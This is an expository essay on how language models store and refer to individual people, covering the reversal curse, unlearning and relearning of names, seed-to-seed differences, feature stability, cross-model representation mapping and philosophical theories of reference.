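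"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named the parent correctly 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent from each pair, it named the child in 33 per cent of cases, even though it had ten attempts and needed only one right answer. This gap may come from the training text, which more often goes from the celebrity to the parent than the other way round. Training to avoid revealing personal information is a less likely cause, because although GPT-4 may have had such training, Llama models without it showed the same gap.

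Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so Berglund and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".

| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

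When the question gave a description, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Rewording each fact 30 times didn't help, and neither did including other facts in both orders. The failure is specific to facts a model learns in its weights, because GPT-4 easily reverses a fact given in the prompt.

The gap has since become much smaller in the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, many of which are not about people. It counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in its original context. GPT-5 could recall 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74 per cent when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. These figures don't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has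 read in only one order, since its training data may well contain many of the facts in both orders.

### A file or a set of one-way links

The reversal curse is consistent with a model learning separate links from Tom Cruise's name to his mother's name and to his films, with a link from his mother's name back to him needing its own training. If the stored pointer to Cruise instead led to a file containing all these facts, a search of such files for "Pfeiffer" would find his.

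Calderon and colleagues object that models do store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it, because the gap disappears in multiple-choice questions. But a multiple-choice question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son lists "Tom Cruise" as an option, so the model can use the link from Cruise to his mother. Reasoning may help similarly, by letting the model generate candidates and check each one. Neither result requires a link from Pfeiffer to Cruise.

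*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the activations of models that could answer reverse questions after being trained to fill in hidden words in each fact. This training raised accuracy on invented celebrities from near zero to 45.0 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, but accuracy dropped back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in standard left-to-right models a simple probe could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. The models seem to have learned a second link instead of merging the two directions into one record, although the probe would miss a complicated connection between them.

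Changing the training data can reduce one-way learning. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These statements contain no information about Alice's husband, but after they were added, a model with a billion parameters went from almost never answering reverse questions correctly to answering about half of them correctly.

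The links that start from one name are not wholly independent either. ROME can use the same key for Curie whichever fact it edits, and Yona and colleagues' entity cells affect many facts about a person at once. So the weights contain something like a shared starting point for facts about a well-known person, which the model can reach easily from a name and less reliably from a description. If the developer trained her model on "Mrs Okafor is the resident in room 9", it might not be able to produce Mrs Okafor's name when asked who lives in room 9. The developer would have to include the fact in the training data in both orders, or put it in the prompt.

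### Making a model forget someone

Researchers mostly test unlearning of individuals on two benchmarks. *RWKU* (2024) covers 200 famous people whom models learned about in their original training. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it unlearn some of them, usually 1, 5 or 10 per cent.

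RWKU has 13,131 questions about the people the model is meant to forget. Some are fill-in-the-blank sentences, some are ordinary or reworded questions, and the hardest are prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Low scores on these are good only if the model keeps its other knowledge, so RWKU also includes questions about related people and tests of general ability.

Because the authors in TOFU are invented, researchers can train a comparison model on all of them except those to be forgotten. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) explains that TOFU's "forget quality" measures how closely the unlearned model resembles this comparison model, while "model utility" measures how much it retains about the other invented authors, real writers and the world. RWKU has no such comparison model because retraining a large model without one famous person is expensive.

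The comparison matters because a model made to forget an author can behave differently from one that never read about that author, which will usually give a plausible wrong answer. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports that older methods mostly produced nonsense when removing 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Its own method scored 0.99 out of 1 for forget quality when removing 1 per cent, or two authors. Maini and colleagues had found none of their baseline methods effective.

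### Names that come back

A good score immediately after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models recovered forgotten answers after further training on texts that did not contain them.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested unlearning on ten TOFU authors. They asked a model for each author's full name, given the author's birthplace and date of birth. After unlearning, the model no longer gave the names. The researchers then trained it on similar questions about other authors. This training included none of the missing names, but the model began to give them again, and after one of the three unlearning methods it recovered them completely. A model could hardly guess names like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in full, so its weights must still have contained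 them.

An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), found that knowledge returns more readily when the new training texts are closer in topic to the forgotten ones. Yoon and colleagues point out that the models also trained more on the closer texts, because those came in larger sets. With equal amounts of training, topic made much less difference, including for the famous people in RWKU. In TOFU, training on other questions about the ten forgotten authors restored fewer names than training on similarly worded questions about unrelated people. Yoon and colleagues conclude that unlearning had mainly suppressed the pattern of the answer ("The full name of the author is …") and left the model's knowledge of the names largely intact.

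The reversal curse may explain part of this difference. For example, the questions about the same authors gave the name and asked for the birthplace, while the test gave the birthplace and asked for the name. Training in one direction would probably not restore the other, whatever the wording.

When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the questions used for unlearning, the names did not reappear in the same test, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. Training a model to refuse questions about the authors gave much weaker protection than unlearning did.

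It is uncertain how far this carries over to real people. A model learns about a TOFU author in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas it learns about a famous person from many documents during its original training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why forgotten knowledge returns, but only for knowledge from fine-tuning. The care-home residents would resemble the invented authors, because the model would also learn about them through fine-tuning.

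### Changed, unreachable or gone

An edited or unlearned model may have kept its pointer to a person and changed the facts attached to it. It may have kept the pointer but lost the way to it from the name. Or the pointer may no longer exist. The three outcomes predict different behaviour:

| Outcome | Questions that use the name | Other names, descriptions or hints | After further training without the facts |
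|---|---|---|---|
| Facts changed | New fact, with unrelated facts intact | New fact | New fact |
| Unreachable by name | No knowledge | Old facts may appear | Old facts may return |
| Gone | No knowledge | No knowledge | No knowledge |

The alias and relation-specificity tests are better evidence of whether the pointer survived than a question about the edited fact alone, because a model could learn to say "medicine" after "Pierre Curie" and lose everything else about him. AlphaEdit's scores suggest that the pointer usually stays and its facts change, since the model gives the new sibling under both names and keeps more than half of the unrelated facts. The lost facts are harder to interpret, because the edit may have damaged either the facts themselves or the route from the name to them.

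When a model stops stating facts about a person after unlearning, the information may be gone or only unreachable. Even without unlearning, GPT-5 fails to recall many facts it has stored. If a forgotten name returns after further training that did not contain it, the information was still there. If nothing returns, as with Yoon and colleagues' varied wording, the information may be gone, or some other training might still bring it back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* recommends giving the same further training to a model that never learned the facts and comparing the two. If they behave alike under many such tests, that is fairly strong evidence that the information is gone. Researchers can make this comparison for an invented author, but hardly for Obama, because they would need a model that had never learned about him.

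All these tests rely on the model's answers, which can't distinguish the pointer from the facts it leads to. Answers also can't settle whether a name still refers to someone when everything the model says about him is false. Entity cells offer a more direct test for the first problem. Someone could make Qwen2.5-7B unlearn Obama and then check neuron 10941 in layer 2. If the neuron no longer responded to his name, but switching it on still produced "Michelle", the pointer would be intact and only the route from the name would be broken. If the neuron responded to his name but switching it on produced nothing, the pointer would still be in the same place but would no longer work. If it did neither, the pointer might be gone, or the model might reach Obama through other neurons. The test would work only for the minority of people and things for which Yona and colleagues found a reliable cell.

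## Finding the same person in a model trained from a new random start

Unlike fine-tuning and editing, retraining starts from new random weights instead of existing ones. If the retrained model has a pointer to Barack Obama, it learned that pointer from scratch, and finding it requires a way to match the new model's parts with the old one's.

### Why a neuron's number means nothing in another model

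A made-up network with two neurons between its input and its output shows the difficulty. Its first input, *a*, is 1 if a text names Anna and 0 otherwise. Its second input, *b*, is 1 if the text names Ben and 0 otherwise. Neuron 1 copies *a*, neuron 2 copies *b*, and the output is 3 × neuron 1 + 5 × neuron 2. In a second network, neuron 1 copies *b*, neuron 2 copies *a*, and the output is 5 × neuron 1 + 3 × neuron 2.

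| Text names | First network: neurons 1 and 2 | Output | Second network: neurons 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 0 | 3 | 0, 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 0, 1 | 5 | 1, 0 | 5 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 8 | 1, 1 | 8 |

The outputs agree for every text, but neuron 1 stands for Anna in one network and for Ben in the other. The same holds for any layer of this kind:

*W*<sub>2</sub> σ(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*) = (*W*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sup>T</sup>) σ(*PW*<sub>1</sub>*x*)

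Here *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the weights into and out of the neurons, σ is the function each neuron applies to its own input, and *P* is any reordering of the neurons. The outgoing weights undo the reordering, so the network computes exactly what it did before, a property called *permutation symmetry*. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and training does not favor any of them, so the random starting weights largely decide what each neuron ends up doing. For example, in the search by Yona and colleagues, the top neuron for Obama had different index numbers in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

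The residual stream can be changed in even more ways without changing the model's answers. Leaving aside the rescaling steps, one could apply any rotation to the whole stream, as long as one also rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. The numbers that describe a direction in one model therefore don't by themselves identify the matching direction in another.

Two trained models also differ in more than the order of their parts. A job done by a single neuron in one model may be spread over twenty in another, and then no reordering will line them up. Some neurons have close counterparts in other models, at least in models that process images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) mentions work from 2023 on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to similar visual concepts in models with different designs and training.

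### The same labels in two families

A pointer can keep its function across separately trained models even though it doesn't keep its location. Binding IDs are the clearest example. Feng and Steinhardt found them in two separately trained families, Pythia and LLaMA. In each model, they estimated the binding ID vectors from the model's own activations, then shifted them among three people in a passage so that each person got the next one's. In the larger models of both families, the answers shifted in the same way.

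Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models learn a few core strategies, whatever their exact training data and settings, because of the nature of written language and the models' built-in tendencies. If they are right, a finding about one large model would hold for others, and the developer could avoid much of the work of studying a successor from scratch.

There is little evidence for such a broad claim. Both families are transformers that encode position by rotating queries and keys, so they are less independent than two families picked at random from all possible designs. The models also share only a method. Each model has its own label vectors, and Oh and Demberg's work on swapped boxes suggests that even the form of the labels differs between Gemma and Llama models. A binding ID picks out whoever comes first or second in a text, so its recurrence can't show that two models refer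 to the same person.

### One recipe, ten random starts

Model families differ in design, data and starting weights. A cleaner test trains the same model several times and changes only the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 new training runs to five existing Pythia runs, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed sets both the initial weights and the way the training program shuffles and packs the documents, so comparing the runs can't separate their effects.

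The runs reached similar accuracy at each size, but they did not give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often two models agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, where chance agreement is 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option 62.5 per cent of the time. Two models with equal scores may therefore know different things. A developer who checked only that a successor knew as many facts about people as the old model could miss that it knew them about different people.

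Probe scores were more stable, staying similar whatever the seed. The researchers trained probes for seven tasks, including named entities and *coreference*, which means working out that "Mrs Okafor" and "she" are the same woman. But they trained a new probe for each model, so the similar scores show that every model contains the information without showing that it lies along matching directions. A named-entity probe also only has to recognise that a word names a person, not identify which person.

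Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of these models instead of their chosen answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>s</sub> *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

The divergence between two models is zero when they give every token the same probability. Suppose that after "Obama's wife is" one model gives "Michelle" 0.8 and "Laura" 0.2, while another gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. At many points in training, Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this divergence over pairs of models from five seeds and over 4,662 places in a test text.

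| Training steps | How the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Every token is about equally likely | Small and unchanging |
| 16 to 256 | By how common each token is, ignoring the context | Shrinks sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | They begin to use the context | Grows sharply |
| After 2,000 | They get better at learning from the context | Shrinks slowly, and faster in larger models |

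In the third phase, every model was still getting better at predicting the text, so models can become less alike even as they improve. The smallest models never converged again and ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

After training, the models agreed well where the next word was common, but where it was rare they were further apart than before any training. This is a demanding comparison, because untrained models all treat every token as about equally likely and so hardly differ. The trained models also agreed more on pronouns and other function words than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. A surname like Okafor is a rare noun, so random differences between runs would probably affect predictions of it more than predictions of "she".

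All these models are small, and the trend with size suggests that commercial models would agree better. The trend might be a little stronger than it looks, because the five runs of the 410-million-parameter model that Fehlauer and colleagues used include seed 3. Van der Wal and colleagues identified seed 3 as one of two outliers with sudden jumps in training error.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found similarities in the way much smaller networks organise their work. They trained a two-layer model with three million parameters from four seeds. For each token in its context, they computed 16 numbers, one per attention head, which measure how small changes to that head's weights relate to the model's error on that token. They then drew a two-dimensional map for each seed, placing tokens with similar numbers close together. Renumbering the heads would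 not change the distances between tokens, so the maps can be compared despite permutation symmetry. On all four maps, the beginnings of words, digits, spaces and repeated phrases tended to occupy the same regions. These categories are very broad, though, and a map that separates them may still put every surname in one place.

### A new seed for the autoencoder or for the model

Someone looking for a particular person inside a model might train a sparse autoencoder and search its features. They could then test whether the same features turn up again after retraining either the autoencoder or the language model from a new random start. Published results mostly cover the easier test, in which only the autoencoder is retrained and the language model stays fixed.

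Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features and keeps only the *k* most active ones at every token. For each value of *k*, they trained three autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They called a feature stable if both other autoencoders had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

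| Features kept per token (*k*) | Features active often enough to study | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

So even with the language model unchanged, between a third and nearly all of the features did not reappear, depending on one setting of the tool. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose, in which two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features. If a developer found a feature for Mrs Okafor and a colleague's autoencoder had no such feature, the disagreement might be due entirely to the autoencoders.

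Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for measures within a single one that predict which features are stable across runs. The best was *neighbour crowding*, the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction but could vary in a crowded region. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active and 0.869 for six measures together.

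To test whether crowded features only seem stable because another feature lies nearby, the researchers compared when the matched features were active. At *k* = 64 and 128, matched pairs responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. This showed that the matches were real. It is less clear why crowding would make features more stable. One suggestion is that crowded regions hold important concepts, for which every run learns many features.

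Lim and colleagues also tested larger Pythia models and GPT-2, where their six measures again predicted which features survive a new autoencoder seed. They did not match features in GPT-2 with features in Pythia, so the result is not evidence that the same features exist in all these models.

Comparing features is harder when the language model is retrained from a new seed, because cosine similarity between directions is meaningless across separately trained spaces. Researchers have to compare when features are active, as in the check above, or first fit a map between the spaces. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. However, some features may have no counterpart even when the spaces are similar overall, and a feature for one obscure person is the kind most likely to lack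 one.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The strongest claim about convergence is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks had different goals, data and kinds of input, such as text and images. If the hypothesis held in full detail, a successor would represent each person in much the same relation to everyone else as the old model did, and the developer could use those relations to find each resident.

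The main evidence uses a measure that ignores both the order of neurons and any rotation of the space. For each item *i*, one lists its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and in model B and counts the overlap:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = |*N*<sub>k</sub><sup>A</sup>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>k</sub><sup>B</sup>(*i*)| / *k*

If Obama's two nearest neighbours are Biden and Clinton in one model and Biden and Merkel in the other, his score is 1/2. The score for the two models is the average over all items. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. The neighbours overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

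The agreement was modest in absolute terms. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with one vision model and one language model, the score was 0.135, so the two models shared between one and two of ten neighbours on average. The score expected by chance is about 0.01.

### How much of the agreement is real, and how fine it is

Several research groups have since challenged the evidence, partly because the way similarity is measured can make large models look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such problems in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures give high scores even to unrelated representations when the models have wide layers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances of getting a high score by luck.

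Their remedy is to shuffle the items of one model, so that captions no longer go with their images, and see how high the best score gets by luck. If τ is the threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

*s*<sub>cal</sub> = max[(*s* − τ) / (*s*<sub>max</sub> − τ), 0]

With a raw score of 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 and a maximum of 1, the corrected score is 0.1/0.7, or 0.14. After this correction, measures that compare the whole layout of the two spaces mostly stopped rising with capability. For one of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

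Koepke and colleagues object that even the shared neighbours are less specific than they seem. Among only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may simply be the other vehicles. In a larger collection, in their example, a vision model might pick out a car in the same pose, while a language model picks out a caption about the same type of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Agreement was stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, at 1 per cent of all items.

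The developer needs fine agreement because she has to identify a particular person. From a vector's coarse neighbourhood, she might learn that it stands for a retired teacher in a care home, but not which one.

But both of her models are language models, and models that take the same kind of input agree much better. In the enlarged collections, pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In another test, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of photographs and compared how the models ranked the distances between pictures of the same kind of thing. The correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98, even across families. This is the most encouraging result on fine detail, although the pictures belonged to a standard set of object categories and the descriptions ran to hundreds of words, which gave the models much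 more information than the name "Mrs Okafor" alone would.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 question how sharp the line between local and global agreement is. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or indirectly. The more capable the models, the more links their trees had in common, which the authors take as agreement about global structure. Agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. Each shared link then counted for

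*w* = exp(−|log *d*<sub>A</sub> − log *d*<sub>B</sub>| / τ)

where *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are its lengths in the two models and τ, here, sets how much mismatch to tolerate. The requirement could be very strict. In what they call the moderate setting, with τ = 0.01, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. The models might therefore agree roughly on distances and still score close to zero.

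Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the groups disagree largely because they apply tests of different strength at different scales. About 88 per cent of the shared links in the spanning trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local evidence. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from holding the number of neighbours fixed while the collection grows, which makes the test finer. The correction for lucky matches can remove a genuine trend when it is applied to the best of many layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle or last layers instead of picking the best pair, the CKA trend kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

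This research gives some reason to expect that two good language models will place most well-known people among similar neighbours, although none of it was about telling individuals apart. It is less certain how closely the distances between people match across the two models, which affects how well one model's space can be mapped onto the other's.

### Mapping one model's space onto another's

The simplest way to find a famous person in both models is to type the name, such as "Barack Obama", into each. The developer needs a map between the two models' activations when a goal, a probe or a monitor uses a vector from the old model, or when the name alone doesn't identify the person.

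The most direct method uses *paired anchors*, people whom both models clearly know:

1. Choose the anchors, and give both models the same sentences about each of them.
2. Record the activation at each name, which gives a vector *x*<sub>i</sub> in the old model and *y*<sub>i</sub> in the new one.
3. Find the matrix *W* that makes Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖*Wx*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>‖² as small as possible.
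4. Take the old model's vector for someone who was not an anchor, multiply it by *W*, and see whose vector in the new model is nearest.

Matching accuracy is the share of people for whom step 4 finds the right person. Testing it on the anchors would prove little. If the vectors have 4,096 entries and there are fewer than 4,096 anchors, some matrix will usually fit all the anchors perfectly but may still fail on everyone else.

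One safeguard is to allow only *orthogonal* maps, which are rotations and reflections. These preserve every distance, so they are much less able to fit chance features of the anchors. If the singular value decomposition of Σ<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> is *USV*<sup>T</sup>, the best orthogonal map is *W* = *UV*<sup>T</sup>. However, an orthogonal map can be exact only if the two models agree on distances, and You and colleagues found that kind of agreement to be weaker. Koepke and colleagues cite one study that fitted a linear map from vision models to language models and another that found an orthogonal map between separately trained models of images and text.

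In a made-up two-dimensional example, the old model has Obama at (1, 0), Merkel at (0, 1) and Mandela at (0.6, 0.8). The new model has Obama at (0, 1) and Merkel at (−1, 0). A quarter turn counterclockwise takes both anchors, Obama and Merkel, to their new positions, and it takes Mandela to (−0.8, 0.6). If the new model's vector for Mandela is (−0.78, 0.62) and no other person's vector is closer to (−0.8, 0.6), the match is correct.

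*Relative representations*, which Moschella and colleagues introduced, avoid fitting a map. They describe each person by his or her similarity to every anchor:

*r*(*x*) = [cos(*x*, *a*<sub>1</sub>), cos(*x*, *a*<sub>2</sub>), …, cos(*x*, *a*<sub>n</sub>)]

Mandela's description in the old model is 0.6 for Obama and 0.8 for Merkel. It would be the same at (−0.8, 0.6) in the new model, because a rotation doesn't change angles, so the two descriptions can be compared directly. This works well for someone who resembles some anchors much more than others. It works less well for two neighboring dentists in Bonn, who may both be about equally unlike every statesman on the list, because their descriptions may then be too similar to tell them apart.

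*Stitching* tests whether a map preserves what a model does with a vector. It runs the first layers of the old model, applies the map to their output, and passes the result to the later layers of the new model. If the old layers process "Obama", the question is who his wife is, and the new layers output "Michelle", the map has preserved something the new model can use as a pointer. According to Koepke and colleagues, a 2015 stitching study of image networks found early layers more interchangeable than later ones. A successful stitch is still ambiguous, because the fitted layer between the two models may compute part of the answer itself. Koepke and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

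The most ambitious method uses no pairs. *Unpaired translation* trains one network, *F*, to turn the old model's vectors into the new model's, and another, *G*, to turn them back. Training rewards *F* for producing vectors that look like the new model's own, and it keeps ‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖² small so that each vector returns to where it started. People are matched only by the shapes of the two clouds of vectors. If *F* swaps two people and *G* swaps them back, both vectors return to where they started even though the match is wrong. The developer rarely needs to take this risk, because she can make as many pairs as she likes by giving both models the same sentences. Unpaired translation would be useful mainly if the old model were gone and only its vectors were left.

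Published successes with these methods give little indication of how often they would match a particular person correctly. Koepke and colleagues point out that work on blind matching of images and words used sets of 100 object categories, and that such results do not scale up to realistic data. Telling a bicycle from a lobster is far easier than telling one retired teacher from another. The studies of seeds, features and neighbours above don't measure how accurately people are matched either.

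A researcher could do a direct test with two existing PolyPythias runs of the same size. She would fit a map between their representations of some well-known people, then use it to match several hundred others, including some who share a name. Because the training data are public, she could report accuracy separately for people who appear in them often and those who appear rarely. However, models of 410 million parameters contain detailed information about few people, so a convincing test would need several seeds of a much larger model.

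### Two errors in a list of 200

Even a high accuracy leaves mistakes in a long list. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a method matches each person correctly with a probability of 0.99, independently of everyone else. In a list of 200 people:

expected errors = 200 × 0.01 = 2

chance of no errors = 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.13

The method would get the whole list right only about one time in eight. For a list of forty, it would have about a 67 per cent chance of making no errors. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting a list of 200 entirely right, it would need to be about 99.97 per cent accurate for each person, or make one error in roughly 3,900.

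The assumption of independence fails in at least one case, when the method pairs each person on the old list with a different person on the new list. Anyone paired wrongly takes someone else's correct match, so one error forces another. In the extreme case, the 200 people form 100 pairs of lookalikes, and each pair has a 1 per cent chance of being swapped. The expected number of errors is still two, but the chance of none rises to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent.

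The errors would not be spread evenly either. An average of 0.99 could mean 0.999 for 150 famous people and 0.963 for 50 obscure ones, in which case the obscure people would account for 1.85 of the two expected errors.

Obscure people are more likely to be mismatched between models. A model's representation of someone who appears in three documents depends heavily on those documents and on what else the model happened to learn around the same time. The results on rare words suggest that separately trained models differ most where they have the least data. The anchors also have to be people whom both models represent well, so the map fits best in the region of the space that contains famous people.

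Namesakes are also harder to match, because their vectors are likely to be close together when they share a name and only the surrounding text separates them. The closer two people's vectors are, the smaller the error in the map that can confuse them. Suppose the map misses by 0.2 in made-up units. If Obama's nearest neighbour is 1.0 away, the match is still correct. If two women called Anna Weber are 0.3 apart, the halfway point is at 0.15, so a miss of 0.2 directly towards the other woman lands closer to her than to the right one.

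The accuracy a developer measures on celebrities would therefore overstate how well the method works for the residents of a care home. The new model's weights would contain nothing about them unless she trained it on their records, and even then they would be among the people with the least training data. With only forty residents, she could at least check every match herself by prompting the new model for a fact that is true of one resident and nobody else in the building.

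## What decides which person a representation refers to

Asking a new model for a fact that fits only one resident is a sensible check, but it assumes that a model's representation refers to whichever person the model's facts fit. Philosophers have known of counterexamples to that assumption for half a century.

Even if retraining preserved every neuron, direction and label, the developer could show only that she had found the same structure again, not that it stands for Mrs Okafor. In the experiments so far, people supplied the referents. Sakata and colleagues, for example, could score their clusters of activations only because their data already gave the true referent of each mention.

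### A name whose description fits someone else

The *description theory* holds that a name means the same as some description and refers to whoever fits it. "Aristotle" might mean "the teacher of Alexander the Great". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names*, later versions use a cluster of descriptions, so a name can still refer to the right person if one of the descriptions is false of them.

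Saul Kripke argued against the description theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). One of his examples is the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name. Richard Dedekind actually discovered them. If the description theory were right, these people would be talking about Dedekind whenever they said "Peano", but they are talking about Peano and are wrong about him. Someone can also refer to Feynman while knowing only that he was a physicist, a description that fits thousands of people.

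Kripke also made up a case in which Kurt Gödel took his famous proof from a man called Schmidt. Later researchers questioned whether people in other cultures share Kripke's judgement about the case. Leiter Reports (2008), a philosophy blog, replies that Kripke expected readers to find it odd and so followed it with the example of Peano. The critics had not tried to show that mathematicians in Hong Kong take "Peano" to refer to Dedekind.

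Kripke's alternative is the *causal-historical* account. Somebody names a baby Peano, and the name passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches people who have never met him. When they use the name, they refer to the man who was given it, whatever they believe about him. Kripke adds that people who learn the name must intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from.

An unbroken chain of use doesn't always preserve what a name refers to. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding that Marco Polo spread. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, explains how a name can change its bearer even though the original naming can't change. After the naming, people usually connect the name to its bearer many more times by using it when they meet the person. If the later meetings are with someone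 else, the name can come to refer to that person instead.

The two theories differ on edited models. When GPT-2 XL outputs after its edit that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, that output is still a false statement about him on the causal theory. On the description theory, enough such edits could leave the name referring to someone else or to nobody. Even on the causal theory, facts are useful evidence of whom a name refers to, because a model that can give the dentist Anna Weber's date of birth probably learned it from texts about her.

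### Whether a model's words refer to anyone

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, build their argument on the fact that no living person has met Peano any more than a language model has. They imagine that Luke, a student, reads a single sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the claim to a friend, and ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Since Luke has no knowledge of Peano, the difference comes from his belonging to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man. The use of the name in a model's training texts also goes back to him, so the model's lack of experience is no special obstacle to referring to him.

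Mandelkern and Linzen say that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, and they leave open whether a model can have even a small child's implicit intention to follow the community's usage.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that Kripke's account needs an intention at every link, and that history without one doesn't settle what a word refers to. The history of "water" involves H<sub>2</sub>O, but wherever there was H<sub>2</sub>O there was also oxygen, so history alone can't explain why the word refers to one and not the other. Similarly, whenever someone used the name "Mrs Okafor" in front of her, her left hand was there too, yet the name refers to her and not her hand. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) also accepts that reference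 depends on facts outside the speaker's head, but holds that it requires the speaker's intentions too.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch accepts that models have no intentions but argues that they don't need any to refer. Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a name's existing reference, which rules out people who take up a name and use it for something else, such as a pet. In Koch's view, a model isn't free to do that because its builders designed it to continue the usage in its training texts, so the design replaces the intention. Koch's later defence, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, adds that this doesn't require a model to process words as people do. The argument is strongest for names with one bearer, since a training method that copies usage in general may still blend the usage of two names that are spelled alike.

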